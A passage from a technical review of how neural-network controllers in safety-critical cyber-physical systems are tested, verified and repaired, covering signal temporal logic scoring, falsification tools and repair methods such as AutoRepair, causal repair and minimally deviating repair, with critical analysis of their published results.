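# Automated Repair of AI Controllers in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems

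## Neural network controllers and how their failures are found

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that computers control through sensors and actuators. Examples include cars with driving assistance, engines, underwater vehicles, pacemakers and insulin pumps. The physical part is the plant, and the part that chooses the actions is the controller. A traditional controller is either a fixed formula that reacts to the measured error (a PID controller) or an optimiser that uses a model of the plant to plan the next few steps (model predictive control, MPC). Engineers increasingly use neural networks as controllers instead.

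*Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for replacing a controller that runs an optimiser during operation with a neural network. The heavy computation moves to training, so there is less risk of an action arriving late because the optimiser was still running. A network can also learn from data to control a plant whose equations nobody has written down. However, the network comes without any proof of safety. If a test of a car's controller finds a run in which the car gets too close to the one in front, engineers have to change a controller whose behaviour depends on hundreds of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. This change is called a repair, and it can create a new failure while removing another.

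### The closed loop

A neural controller maps the observed state of the plant to a control action. Write s for the state, a for the action, π for the controller and f for the physics of the plant. At each time step t,

a(t) = π(s(t)), and then s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t)).

The controller and plant form a closed loop, in which each action changes the next state that the controller receives. A run is one execution of this loop from a given starting state and input.

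In adaptive cruise control, the plant is the following car. Its sensors measure its own speed and the speed and position of the car ahead, and the network outputs an acceleration. The car ahead is outside the control loop, so its motion is an input signal. The same controller can therefore be safe in calm traffic and unsafe behind a driver who brakes hard. The networks are tiny by current AI standards. In *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked with cruise controllers of 450 and 1,800 weights. The plant in such experiments is nearly always a simulation, usually in Simulink, the block-diagram software that much of industry uses for control design.

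Engineers usually train the network by reinforcement learning or by imitation (supervised learning). In reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In imitation, engineers collect pairs of states and control actions from an existing controller or from operating records, and fit the network to reproduce the action for each state. Neither method directly optimises the safety requirement. The reward in reinforcement learning only approximates what the designers want. The error in imitation is averaged over the recorded states, so it can be small even when the network makes a large mistake in the rare state where braking matters most.

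### Why no single action has a correct label

Most methods for repairing neural networks are designed for classifiers, especially image classifiers. If a network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a person can supply the correct label, and the repair algorithm changes the network's weights until its output matches. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues built their repair method, ContrRep, around the observation that a controller's outputs have no such labels.

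Suppose the car is 48 metres behind another at 26 metres per second, and the network commands gentle braking. Whether that is correct depends on what the car ahead does next and on what the network commands over the following seconds. The car may keep the gap by braking gently now and firmly later, or the other way round, so engineers can only judge the run as a whole. The same problem arises in the mountain car, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. The car reaches the hilltop on the right only if it first backs up the slope on the left to gather momentum. Anyone labelling actions one at a time would probably mark those leftward moves as wrong.

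The feedback loop can also delay the effect of a controller's mistake. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song et al., 2023) describes a cruise-control run in which the gap falls below the safe distance for a while because the car began to brake too late. The wrong decision came before the violation, and the controller may have acted correctly while the violation lasted.

A violated requirement therefore counts as evidence that the controller took a wrong action at some point, provided that some other sequence of actions would have kept the run safe. If the car ahead stops suddenly at short range, there may be no such sequence, and then repairing the controller cannot help. The AutoRepair paper explicitly assumes that the controller's decisions account for the unsafe behaviour. AutoRepair creates the missing labels by searching for a corrected sequence of control actions, then retrains the controller on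 it. ContrRep uses no labels and evaluates each candidate controller on whole runs.

### Signal temporal logic and the robustness score

Judging whole runs automatically requires a precise language for requirements. Nearly all the work on controller repair uses signal temporal logic (STL), whose formulas describe signals over time. According to *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020), the true-or-false reading of STL goes back to Maler and Nickovic in 2004, and the numerical reading to Fainekos and Pappas in 2006. The numerical reading gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. The size of the score is the margin. (It has nothing to do with robustness against adversarial inputs, an unrelated use of the word.)

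The rules work from the inside of a formula outwards. An elementary condition compares some quantity f, computed from the signals, with zero. Every other operator combines the scores of its parts:

| Formula | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| f ≥ 0 | the condition holds now | the present value of f |
| not A | A fails | minus the score of A |
| A and B | both hold | the smaller of the two scores |
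| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of the two scores |
| always A, from time a to b | A holds throughout the window | the smallest score of A in the window |
| eventually A, from time a to b | A holds at some moment in the window | the largest score of A in the window |
| A until B, from time a to b | B comes true in the window, and A holds up to then | for each moment in the window, take the smaller of B's score there and A's lowest score up to there; then take the largest of these values |

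A score of exactly zero is a matter of convention, and Lu and colleagues count it as success.

ContrRep's requirement for cruise control, with the fixed part of the gap at 10 metres as in AutoRepair, is: always (gap ≥ 10 + 1.4·speed and speed ≤ 30). The term 1.4·speed stands for the braking distance. Take a run with just three samples:

| Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Required gap (m) | Gap margin | Speed margin | Score of the sample |
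|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 45.0 | 5.0 | 5 | 5 |
| 48 | 26 | 46.4 | 1.6 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 44 | 26 | 46.4 | −2.4 | 4 | −2.4 |

The "and" is scored as the smaller margin in each row, and the "always" as the smallest of the resulting values, 5, 1.6 and −2.4. The run therefore scores −2.4, which means the car was 2.4 metres too close at its worst moment.

Reducing a run to that number loses a good deal of information. A run that is 2.4 metres short for an instant scores the same as one that is 2.4 metres short for half a minute. Anything that happens between two samples is not recorded.

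The minimum also compares quantities that have no common unit, so in the first row 5 metres ties with 5 metres per second. With an ample gap and a speed of 29 metres per second, the run scores 1, but the same run scores 3.6 if the speed limit is written in kilometres per hour. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2019) calls this the "scale problem", and *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives an example. Its requirement is that speed stays below 50 for ten seconds, or that engine speed exceeds 2,700 revolutions per minute at some point within thirty. In a run where speed peaks at 5 and engine speed at 1,000, the two parts score 45 and −1,700, and the "or" returns 45. Next to numbers in the thousands, 45 looks like a near miss, even though the speed never came near its limit.

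Rescaling by a positive factor does not change any signs, so the choice of units cannot turn an unsafe run into a safe one. But it does change which of two runs looks worse, and search and repair algorithms depend on that ranking. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) recommends the usual remedy of first dividing each signal by its known operating range.

### Random simulation, falsification and verification

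The simplest way to find failures is to run the system many times on random inputs and compute the score of each run. Lyu, Song and colleagues did this for AutoRepair, sampling 10,000 runs for each of six controllers, plus 1,000 more for testing. Between 82.0 and 98.1 per cent of the 10,000 were safe, depending on the controller. One of the two cruise controllers failed in 318 runs and the other in 1,800. Random sampling is adequate for failures this common but poor at finding rare ones. A fault that occurs in one run in a thousand has about a 37 per cent chance of never appearing in a thousand independent runs.

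Falsification uses optimisation, rather than luck, to look for an unsafe run. It searches for the starting state and input signal that make the score as small as possible. If the score is negative, the input that produced it is a counterexample. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car whose speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Seven numbers describe the throttle over the run and three describe the brake, so the search has ten dimensions. With full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the window and the score is +0.42. Full throttle throughout raises the peak to 120.2 and lowers the score to −0.21. A pass-or-fail test would not distinguish the first run from any other safe run, but the score shows that it is close to the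 limit, so the search can continue near it.

The nested minima and maxima give the score kinks and many local low points, so falsifiers mostly use methods that need no derivatives and treat the simulator as a black box. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists eight entrants in the annual contest for such tools. ARIsTEO searches on a faster approximation of the model, then checks the results on the original. ATheNA adds hints that its developers wrote by hand after reverse-engineering each model, and CRLFal trains a reinforcement learner to produce dangerous inputs. The organisers check every submitted counterexample. A few tools also examine the network's internals. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes one of these, FalsifyAI, as the first of its kind for neural controllers. It keeps inputs that increase coverage (a measure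 of how much of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised) and searches around promising ones for lower scores.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a language model to propose the inputs, and on 14 of 21 requirements it needed fewer simulations on average than the established tools. On six of them it typically succeeded at the first attempt, which a purely numerical optimiser could hardly do except by luck. They attribute this to the model inferring what to try from names such as "throttle" and "speed". That is plausible, but these benchmarks have been public for years and may have been in the model's training data.

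A search can prove that the simulated system is unsafe by finding a counterexample, but it cannot prove that the system is safe. More computing time without a counterexample only makes the absence of a failure more believable. Nguyen, Mohan and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this limit in *REAFFIRM* for Breach, the falsifier their repair tool depends on. They use Breach anyway because verifying systems that mix continuous physics with discrete switching is undecidable in general.

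Verification is meant to guarantee that the requirement holds for every starting state in some region. Verifiers for neural controllers are typically sound, meaning that every run from a region they report as safe satisfies the requirement, but incomplete, meaning that some safe regions fail the check. A verifier cannot follow infinitely many runs one by one, so it computes an envelope that is certain to contain them all. The network's curved activation functions make this envelope larger than necessary, so the envelope can touch the unsafe zone even when no real run does, which leaves the result inconclusive.

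Lu and colleagues used a verifier of this kind, Verisig, on an underwater vehicle and a mountain car. They split the vehicle's starting states into 2,000 regions, each 0.1 metres by 1 degree of heading, and the car's into 900. Verifying one region took an average of 360 seconds for the vehicle and 1,975 seconds for the car. Running them all in sequence would take about 200 hours and 490 hours respectively, though they can run in parallel. They also simulated 100 random starts from each region. Together, the results divide the regions into those verified as safe, those with a known failure, and those whose safety is unknown because no simulation failed but Verisig could not prove them safe.

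Both cases are small, with only two quantities that vary in the starting state. The guarantee also applies only to the computer model, which for the underwater vehicle assumes negligible measurement noise.

### The test systems

Experiments on controller repair often use the same few systems. The most common is adaptive cruise control, usually in a version from MathWorks, the maker of Simulink, with runs of 50 seconds.

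Toyota released a model of an engine's fuel control in which the controller must keep the air-to-fuel ratio near a reference value while the pedal angle and engine speed vary. AutoRepair allows a deviation of 15 per cent and ContrRep allows 20 per cent, both over 30 seconds. The falsification contest allows 0.7 per cent on its version of the model, after an initial settling period. Success rates on "fuel control" from different papers therefore cannot be compared without checking the threshold each one uses.

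The water tank is simpler. Its controller sets the flow of water so that the level follows a changing reference. The level must stay within 0.86 of the reference during three one-second windows, which are timed to let the level settle after each change.

The underwater vehicle comes from a challenge problem of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It scans a pipe on the seabed at constant speed, and its controller chooses the turning angle. For 30 seconds the vehicle must stay more than 10 and less than 50 metres from the pipe. The mountain car must reach the hilltop at some point within 110 time steps, which is an "eventually" requirement, while the other systems have "always" requirements. Lu and colleagues repaired controllers trained by reinforcement learning for both the underwater vehicle and the mountain car. Before repair, about 45 per cent of the sampled starting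 states led to failure for the underwater vehicle, and 91 per cent for the mountain car.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In its neural version, a set of networks replaces a very large lookup table and maps the geometry of an encounter to one of five advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn left or right. Researchers mostly write its requirements as constraints on a network's output for a given range of inputs, without simulating the flight. This makes exact proofs much easier, but they establish less about closed-loop behavior.

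### Repair and regression

A repair changes an existing controller to remove unsafe behaviour that somebody has already found. The idea is older than neural controllers. REAFFIRM, a tool by Nguyen and colleagues, repairs hand-built Simulink designs. An engineer writes a pattern of edits with one number left open, and Breach searches for a value of that number under which it can no longer find a violation. In their cruise-control example, the car estimates its speed from both GPS and wheel sensors, and an attacker falsifies the GPS signal. The edit adds a copy of the control logic that ignores GPS, and the open number is how far the two sensors' readings must differ before the car switches to the copy. The tool searched between 0 and 50 and chose about 7.09.

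A hand-built design has parts with names, and the engineer could see which one to change. A neural controller has only its weights, and the same weights produce the action in every state. Altering them for one situation can alter the behaviour in all the others. (A shield, which overrides dangerous actions while the system runs, avoids this by leaving the network alone, though a mistaken override can cause failures of its own.)

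A regression is a behaviour that was safe before the repair and is unsafe after it. Lu and colleagues give the example of a hospital robot that reaches its patient reliably except when it starts from the kitchen. After the repair, it reaches the patient from the kitchen too, but drives dangerously in the patient's bedroom. The overall success rate can hide a regression. If a controller passes 80 of 100 tests before a repair and 90 afterwards, the repair may have fixed ten failures without causing any new ones, or fixed all twenty and caused failures in ten tests that used to pass.

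ContrRep, by Lyu and colleagues, and the method of Lu and colleagues measure differently what a repair breaks. Lyu and colleagues rerun a fixed set of tests on the repaired controller and report the share of formerly passing tests that now fail. Each of these failures is certainly a regression in the simulator, but the measure misses regressions outside the test set. Lu and colleagues count the regions that passed verification before the repair and no longer pass. Verification covers every starting state in a region, including those nobody thought to simulate. However, because the verifier is incomplete, a region can stop passing even though every run from it remains safe. Losing the proof may still matter for a medical device or a car, since the proof was the reason for trusting the controller in that region.

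## Retraining the controller on corrected behaviour

Retraining a controller requires corrected actions as labels, and methods differ in how they generate them. AutoRepair corrects the actions in each unsafe run. Causal repair changes the controller's responses to particular states until one failed run succeeds, then undoes as many of the changes as it can. Minimally deviating repair pairs the network with a planner that has a model of the plant, and trains the network on the planner's overrides.

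### Locating the violating stretch of a run

When a run has a negative robustness score, AutoRepair first looks for the part of the run that made the score negative, which Lyu and colleagues call the violation episode. A diagnosis algorithm works down through the STL formula and collects the moments at which an elementary condition caused the failure. If the requirement is that the gap to the car ahead always exceeds 5 metres, the episode is the stretch during which the gap is 5 metres or less. The algorithm follows only the part of an "and" that failed, but it includes the whole time window of a failed "eventually" because the condition never held during it.

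Suppose the gap is too small from second 20 to second 26. AutoRepair will replace some of the controller's actions with a new control signal, called the patch, and the timing of this episode limits when the patch can act. The patch has to start by second 20, or the first part of the violation would remain. It may start as early as second 0, which matters because the wrong decision usually comes before its effect. It has to end by second 26, because later actions can't undo the violation.

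The argument for the first limit holds only for "always" requirements. With an "eventually" requirement such as the mountain car's, the episode starts when the window opens, so the rule would force the patch to start at once. A later correction might also get the car up the hill. This did not affect AutoRepair's experiments, which used only "always" requirements.

### Searching for the replacement signal

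The search has two objectives. The patch should raise the robustness score, computed up to the end of the violation episode, as far above zero as possible, and it should differ as little as possible from the original actions. Lyu and colleagues want a small change because a large one could make the system perform worse in respects other than safety, and because extreme actions would make poor training data. In the experiments, they split the second objective into distance in space and distance in time, so the search had three objectives.

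A control signal has a value at every moment, which is too many values to search over directly. The patch is therefore made of straight-line segments, and six numbers describe it completely: its start time, its end time and its values at four points in between. For the cruise controller, a candidate patch might start at second 14, end at second 21 and pass through accelerations of −0.5, −2, −2 and −1 metres per second squared.

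A genetic algorithm called NSGA-II chooses the six numbers. It evolves a population of 40 candidate patches over 10 generations. In each generation, it combines pairs of candidates, alters some at random and keeps the better ones. It evaluates each candidate by simulating the run with the patch in place, so it needs no equations for the plant.

With several objectives there is usually no single best candidate. A patch that brings the score to +3 with a large change to the actions and one that reaches +0.1 with a small change are both worth keeping. A patch that reaches +2 with an even larger change than the first is not, because the first beats it on both counts. The candidates that no other candidate beats in this way form the Pareto front, and AutoRepair has to pick one of them. Lyu and colleagues tried three rules, each of which considers only the patches that make the episode safe:

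- MinSat takes the patch with the lowest score.
- Similar takes the patch that changes the original actions least.
- Random takes any of them.

AutoRepair then reruns the system. The original controller acts until the patch starts, the patch supplies the actions until it ends, and then the controller takes over again. The car is now in a different position than at the same point in the previous run, so the controller may cause a new violation. AutoRepair diagnoses each new run and searches again until the whole run is safe. The published algorithm has no step for abandoning a run that no patch can make safe.

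The states and actions of the corrected run go into the retraining data. Lyu and colleagues then train the original network on this data without changing the other training settings. They suggest searching for a better network architecture as an alternative, but did not test this.

### Results on six controllers

The experiments covered two controllers each for cruise control, engine fuel control and the water tank. All six are small networks with three hidden layers of 5 to 30 neurons. After each repair, Lyu and colleagues ran the new controller on the input signals from the 10,000 retraining runs and the 1,000 test runs. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of runs that were safe, first on the retraining inputs and then on the test inputs.

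| Controller | Original | MinSat | Similar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 96.8 / 97.4 | 75.6 / 76.0 | 97.8 / 97.9 | 96.3 / 97.1 |
| Cruise control 2 | 82.0 / 84.1 | 95.4 / 96.7 | 81.0 / 81.9 | 71.9 / 72.3 |
| Fuel control 1 | 82.9 / 85.4 | 82.3 / 83.7 | 96.0 / 96.3 | 99.4 / 99.6 |
| Fuel control 2 | 86.6 / 85.5 | 91.5 / 91.9 | 81.1 / 81.5 | 90.5 / 90.3 |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0 / 84.0 | 86.1 / 85.8 | 86.8 / 85.9 | 93.1 / 92.5 |
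| Water tank 2 | 98.1 / 97.7 | 98.2 / 97.8 | 98.2 / 97.8 | 98.5 / 98.1 |

Each rule improved four of the six controllers and made the other two worse. The first cruise controller had the largest drop, from 97.4 to 76.0 per cent on the test inputs under MinSat. Its failures rose from 26 to 240 of the 1,000 tests, so at least 214 of those were new. The second cruise controller fell from 84.1 to 72.3 per cent under Random.

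Some of the improvements are also very small. The second water tank's gain under MinSat is a single run out of 1,000. Of the 18 combinations of controller and rule, eight gained more than one percentage point on the test inputs, five lost more than one, and five changed by one point or less. The table gives one figure per combination and doesn't show how much the results vary when the search or training is repeated. Search and training both involve chance, so some of the differences between the rules may be luck.

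Lyu and colleagues summarise the test results as gains of between 0.4 and 14.2 points, using the best of the three rules for each controller. Averaged over the six controllers, the original safety rate on the test inputs is 89.0 per cent. The rate after repair is 88.7 per cent with MinSat (the default rule), 90.2 with Similar, 91.7 with Random and 96.1 with the best rule for each controller. Choosing the rule after seeing the test results overstates the method's benefit, because an engineer has to choose before the controller goes into use.

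In this case, though, the engineer could have made the same choices without seeing the test results. For all six controllers, the rule with the highest rate on the retraining inputs also has the highest rate on the test inputs, so training all three versions and keeping the one that did best on the retraining inputs would have given exactly the same 96.1 per cent. The table therefore supports using AutoRepair to generate candidate repairs, provided someone checks them and discards the bad ones, but it gives little reason to trust any single repair. Knowing the plant does not help in choosing a rule, since Similar is the best rule for one cruise controller and makes the other worse.

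The retrained controllers still failed on between 0.6 and 28.1 per cent of the 10,000 inputs used for retraining. If the search succeeded on every unsafe run, the retraining data contained a safe run for each of these inputs, so the failures must come from the step in which the network learns from those runs. Lyu and colleagues also name the quality of the retraining as a possible cause, and suggest tuning its settings or trying another rule.

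This step could go wrong in at least three ways, though the experiments do not separate them. First, a patch is a schedule of actions over time, while the network has to learn a rule that maps states to actions. From nearly the same state, one corrected run may brake early and gently and another late and hard. A network that best fits both will do something in between, which may keep neither run safe.

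The network reproduces the corrected actions only approximately, so small errors can also build up and carry the car into states the data doesn't cover. MinSat picks runs that only just satisfy the requirement, so a slight error is enough to make them unsafe. That would fit the collapse of the first cruise controller, but then it is odd that MinSat gave the best result on the second.

Since all these inputs were random, a falsifier might still find failures in a controller that passed 99.6 per cent of its tests.

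### Effects on performance and running time

A repair can make a car safer simply by making it drive more slowly. To check for such effects, Lyu and colleagues compared the original controllers with the MinSat repairs on other measures. For cruise control, they compared the distance travelled, the deviation from the intended speed while the car was safe, the share of time the requirement held, the speed of recovery after a disturbance, and comfort, measured as the fastest change in acceleration. For the fuel controller and the water tank, they compared the size of the control error and the share of time the requirement held.

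The paper reports little loss of performance overall. The second cruise controller, whose test safety rate rose by 12.6 points, travelled almost as far as before and kept its speed almost as well. The second fuel controller became safer, but its average control error grew. The first water tank controller spent more time within its requirement, but that measure is so closely tied to safety that this is hardly a separate benefit. The paper presents these comparisons as charts of normalised values, so the size of each effect is hard to judge.

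The search took on average between 172 seconds (water tank 1) and 632 seconds (fuel control 2) to repair one unsafe run. Simulating one full run takes between 1.1 and 2.5 seconds, so a repair takes as long as roughly 160 to 280 full runs. A complete search evaluates about 400 candidates, but it probably takes less time than 400 full runs because it only needs the score up to the end of the violation episode.

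The total computing time depends mostly on how many runs are unsafe. The second water tank controller had 192 unsafe runs, which took about 14 hours of computing to repair. The second cruise controller had 1,800, which took about 280 hours. The runs are independent, so Lyu and colleagues could spread the work over 20 cloud machines, and the whole evaluation took about 20 days. That is practical during development when each simulation takes one or two seconds. A detailed vehicle model that takes ten minutes per run would multiply the computing time by several hundred.

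### Causal repair

AutoRepair assumes that the controller caused the violation. In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) tried to test that assumption and to identify which of the controller's responses caused the failure. They used Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation. Roughly, a set of facts is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred, if changing those facts could have changed the outcome, and if no smaller part of the set meets these conditions. The facts here are statements such as "at this position and speed, the controller commands this much force".

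The method needs an exact, deterministic simulator of the closed loop that reports whether a given controller succeeds from one fixed starting state. Engineers must be able to observe which action the network gives for each state, but they do not need access to its weights or other internals.

Because there are infinitely many states, the algorithm first divides them into cells. It makes the cells smaller until all the states in a cell receive nearly the same action and a controller that uses one fixed action per cell fails in the same way as the network. For the mountain car, 18 intervals of position and 14 of velocity gave a table of 252 cells that approximated the network, with each cell assigned one of 20 levels of force.

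The second step is to find any table that succeeds. The algorithm fills in all the entries at random, simulates the result and repeats this until a run succeeds or it reaches a set number of attempts, N. If p is the share of successful tables that engineers are prepared to overlook, then

N = (1/p − 1)·z²,

where z is about 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With p = 0.001, N is 3,838. After that many failures in a row, the algorithm concludes with 95 per cent confidence that at most one table in a thousand would succeed.

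A failed search is weak evidence that the controller is not at fault, although Lu and colleagues take it as a sign that the cause lies elsewhere, for example in the environment or in another component. There are 20^252 possible tables, or about 10^328, and good controllers may be extremely rare among them. If one table in a million succeeded, 3,838 random attempts would almost certainly miss them all, although the controller could easily be at fault. Lu and colleagues concede in their discussion that a tiny share of a huge space can still be a very large number of tables. A successful search does establish that different actions would have saved this particular run.

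In the third step, the algorithm moves each entry of the successful table back towards the network's original action, one level at a time, and keeps a change only if the run still succeeds. For example, if the network commands force level 5 in some cell and the random table has level 12, the algorithm tries 11, then 10, and so on. The remaining changes are meant to be the smallest set that repairs the run. Moving one level at a time took 1,231 simulations and about two and a half hours for the mountain car. A version that uses binary search took 880 simulations and 83 minutes.

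The original network did not get the car from rest at the bottom of the valley to the hilltop in time. The search found three successful tables, and all three still worked after the third step. In the table the paper describes in detail, 153 of the 252 cells still had a different action from the network's.

The 153 changes cannot be the smallest set, because the run lasts at most 110 steps and so passes through at most 110 cells. At least 43 of the changes therefore have no influence on it. The algorithm probably keeps unnecessary changes because it goes through the cells only once. A change may be necessary when the algorithm tests it but become irrelevant after other changes have sent the car along a different path. A search that restores entries one at a time would also miss entries that can only be restored together.

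These leftover changes do no harm from the starting state used in the experiment, but they are untested from any other. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they repaired the controller for only one starting state and that the result may violate the requirement from others. The repair also produces a table rather than a network. They ran the table directly in place of the original controller. Getting a network back would mean training one on the table, with the same learning problem that AutoRepair has.

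The method also scales poorly to larger plants. Two state variables with about 15 intervals each give a few hundred cells, but six would give more than 11 million. Causal repair is therefore more useful for diagnosing a single failure in a small system than for producing a deployable controller.

### Imitating a safe planner

Both methods so far search for corrected actions with little guidance. A planner with a model of the plant can compute them instead. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) pairs a neural controller with a planner based on model predictive control. At each step, the planner simulates the network's behaviour over the next few steps and allows the network's action if the forecast is safe. If the forecast is unsafe, the planner checks whether any continuation after that action would keep the system safe. It substitutes its own action only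 if no such continuation exists.

Such a pair could stay in operation, an option discussed in a later section. Zhou and colleagues wanted to rely less on the planner because switching back and forth between two controllers can make a car lurch or weave, and because the planner is slow. In their driving experiment, it took 0.39 seconds on average to compute an action, compared with 0.0003 seconds for the network. The car needed a new action every 0.03 seconds, so the planner as implemented was about 13 times too slow for real driving.

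Their simplest repair trains the network to imitate the pair's behaviour. Engineers run the network and planner together, record every state and the action the pair took in it, and train the network on all the records so far. They repeat this with the updated network until the planner no longer intervenes in the sampled runs. Repetition solves part of AutoRepair's problem, because when the retrained network drifts into new states, the next round records those states too, with safe actions for them.

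The disadvantage is that the planner only cares about safety. It picks any action that avoids a violation, however slow or awkward, and the network learns to do the same. Zhou and colleagues derive a limit on the loss. Let the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1, let H be the length of the run, and let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be the probabilities that the planner intervenes at least once, twice and three times. If the original network was optimal for its task, the extra cost of running it with the planner is at most

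ε₁·H + ε₂·(H − 1) + ε₃·H·(H − 1)/2.

They conclude from the last term that the loss can grow with the square of the run length, but it cannot, because the cost is at most 1 per step and the total therefore cannot exceed the number of steps. In a run of 400 steps, the last term alone exceeds this maximum once ε₃ is above about 0.5 per cent, so the formula is informative only when repeated interventions are rare.

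Their answer to the loss of performance is minimally deviating repair. It looks for a network that never triggers the planner and otherwise acts as much like the original as possible. Write π₀ for the original controller and π for the new one with weights θ. The quantity to minimise is

J(θ) = ½ · Σ ‖π(s) − π₀(s)‖²,

summed over the states s that the new controller visits. The deviation is thus a difference in actions. (In their 2025 review of repair methods, Lu and colleagues describe the method as minimising the change in the network's weights, which is not how Zhou and colleagues define it.)

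The difficulty is that J depends on the weights, while safety depends on the states that the system passes through. For small changes, the two are connected by

δa ≈ (∂π/∂s)·δs + (∂π/∂θ)·δθ,

where δs, δa and δθ are small shifts in the state, the action and the weights. The equation makes it possible to work with shifts in the run and leave the weights for later. The repair then proceeds as follows:

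1. Run the simple repair until the planner no longer intervenes, and record the resulting safe runs.
2. Compute small shifts to the states and actions of these runs that bring the controller closer to the original. The shifted runs must still obey the model of the plant and remain safe.
3. Train the network on the shifted runs.
4. Apply the simple repair again, in case training has made the network unsafe, and return to step 2. Stop when the deviation no longer falls noticeably.

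Step 2 always has a solution, because the recorded runs are already safe and a shift of zero is allowed. The procedure fails if the simple repair in step 1 does not produce a safe network.

The first experiment added a requirement that the mountain car's speed not exceed 0.02 when it reaches the hilltop. The original network took 83.8 steps on average and arrived too fast. After the simple repair, it arrived slowly enough but took 89.3 steps. After the minimally deviating repair, it took 84.9 steps, met the speed limit in every run and never triggered the planner. This repair added about a fifth as many steps as the simple one.

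The second experiment took place in CARLA, a driving simulator. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on recordings of manual driving at 8 metres per second in the middle of the lane. They then put a frictionless patch, like ice, on a roundabout. The car was required to return within 5 seconds if it left its lane, but it skidded out and the network did not bring it back. The planner had only an approximate model of the car.

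| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 |
| Original, with ice | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 |
| Original and planner, with ice | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 |
| Simple repair, with ice | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Minimally deviating repair, with ice | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 |

Both repairs brought the car back into its lane without the planner, but the simple repair had also learned the planner's heavy braking. The minimally deviating repair kept nearly the original speed and stayed closer to the middle of the lane than the planner did.

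Zhou and colleagues then removed the ice and ran both repaired networks on the original roundabout, which the unrepaired network had driven without trouble. The network from the simple repair steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane. It soon returned, so it may still have met the five-second requirement, but a test on the repaired situation alone would miss this kind of side effect. The network from the minimally deviating repair stayed in its lane.

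The evidence is narrow, though, because the experiment used one roundabout with one patch of ice, always in the same place. Since its inputs included the car's position, the network could have learned to correct its steering at that particular spot, as the simple repair evidently did. The experiment does not show that either network could handle ice anywhere else.

Minimally deviating repair also requires more than AutoRepair does, namely a plant model accurate enough for planning and a planner that can find a safe action. Lyu and colleagues object that the method depends on an assumed safe "oracle". If the model is wrong about braking distances, the network will learn unsafe actions from it, and the planner will not detect them because it checks them against the same model. The method also assumes that the original controller is worth imitating, but staying close to a network that fails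 from most starting states is a poor goal.

Even when these conditions hold, a small deviation does not guarantee that safe runs stay safe. Lu and colleagues (2025) make this point about small changes in the weights, and it also applies to small changes in the actions. A run that cleared the requirement by 10 centimetres can fail after a tiny change in braking. J also adds up deviations only over the states in the recorded runs (20 runs per round for the mountain car and 10 for the roundabout), so it does not restrict what the network does in other states. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, which a later section covers, this method failed to keep all the behaviour that a verifier had proved safe.

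### Work from 2026

The idea of correcting runs before training on them has spread to robots that learn from demonstrations. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026) corrects flawed demonstrations using temporal behaviour trees, another formal way of describing how a task should unfold over time.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) tested repeated controller repair on four systems by adding obstacles in sequence, with five configurations per system. Retraining globally after each change often failed to restore safety. To check whether a poorly chosen learning rate was responsible, the study repeated the retraining in every configuration with rates of 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001. The paper's own method, which confines the repair to a limited region, restored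 safety for every obstacle within the time allowed.

The developers of the competing method made the comparison, and they had less reason to get the best out of retraining. The local repair is also sensitive to the size of its region, since too small a region can make the repair impossible and too large a region can make it run out of time.

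## Locating faulty weights and searching for better ones

Retraining can shift every weight in a network, whereas ContrRep changes only a few. It is based on Lyu and colleagues' assumption that a few badly tuned weights cause the failures and that a repair should change only those. Earlier tools for repairing classifiers rely on the same assumption.

This assumption combines the claim that only a few weights are wrong with the claim that changing a few weights is enough. A poorly trained network could have small errors in all its weights, and changing ten of them might still compensate. Repair only needs the second claim to be true, but if the first is false, there is no definite set of faulty weights to locate.

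### From lines of code to weights

The methods for locating faulty weights come from debugging ordinary software. Engineers run a program on many tests and count how often each line runs in failing and in passing tests. A line that runs mostly in failing tests is suspicious. DeepFault (Eniser et al., 2019) applied this counting to the neurons of a classifier, treating a neuron as having run when its output exceeds a threshold.

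Arachne, a repair tool for classifiers by Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2023), works on individual weights. *SpectAcle* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Arachne ranks weights by the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the network's error would change if the weight changed slightly, and by the forward impact, which measures how much the weight contributes to the network's output. Arachne then searches for new values for the weights it identifies as suspicious.

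The gradient of the loss requires a correct label for each input, which a controller does not have. The forward impact only requires the network itself. For a weight w that multiplies an input x on its way into a neuron, it is

| w·x / Σ|wₘ·xₘ| × ∂a/∂y |,

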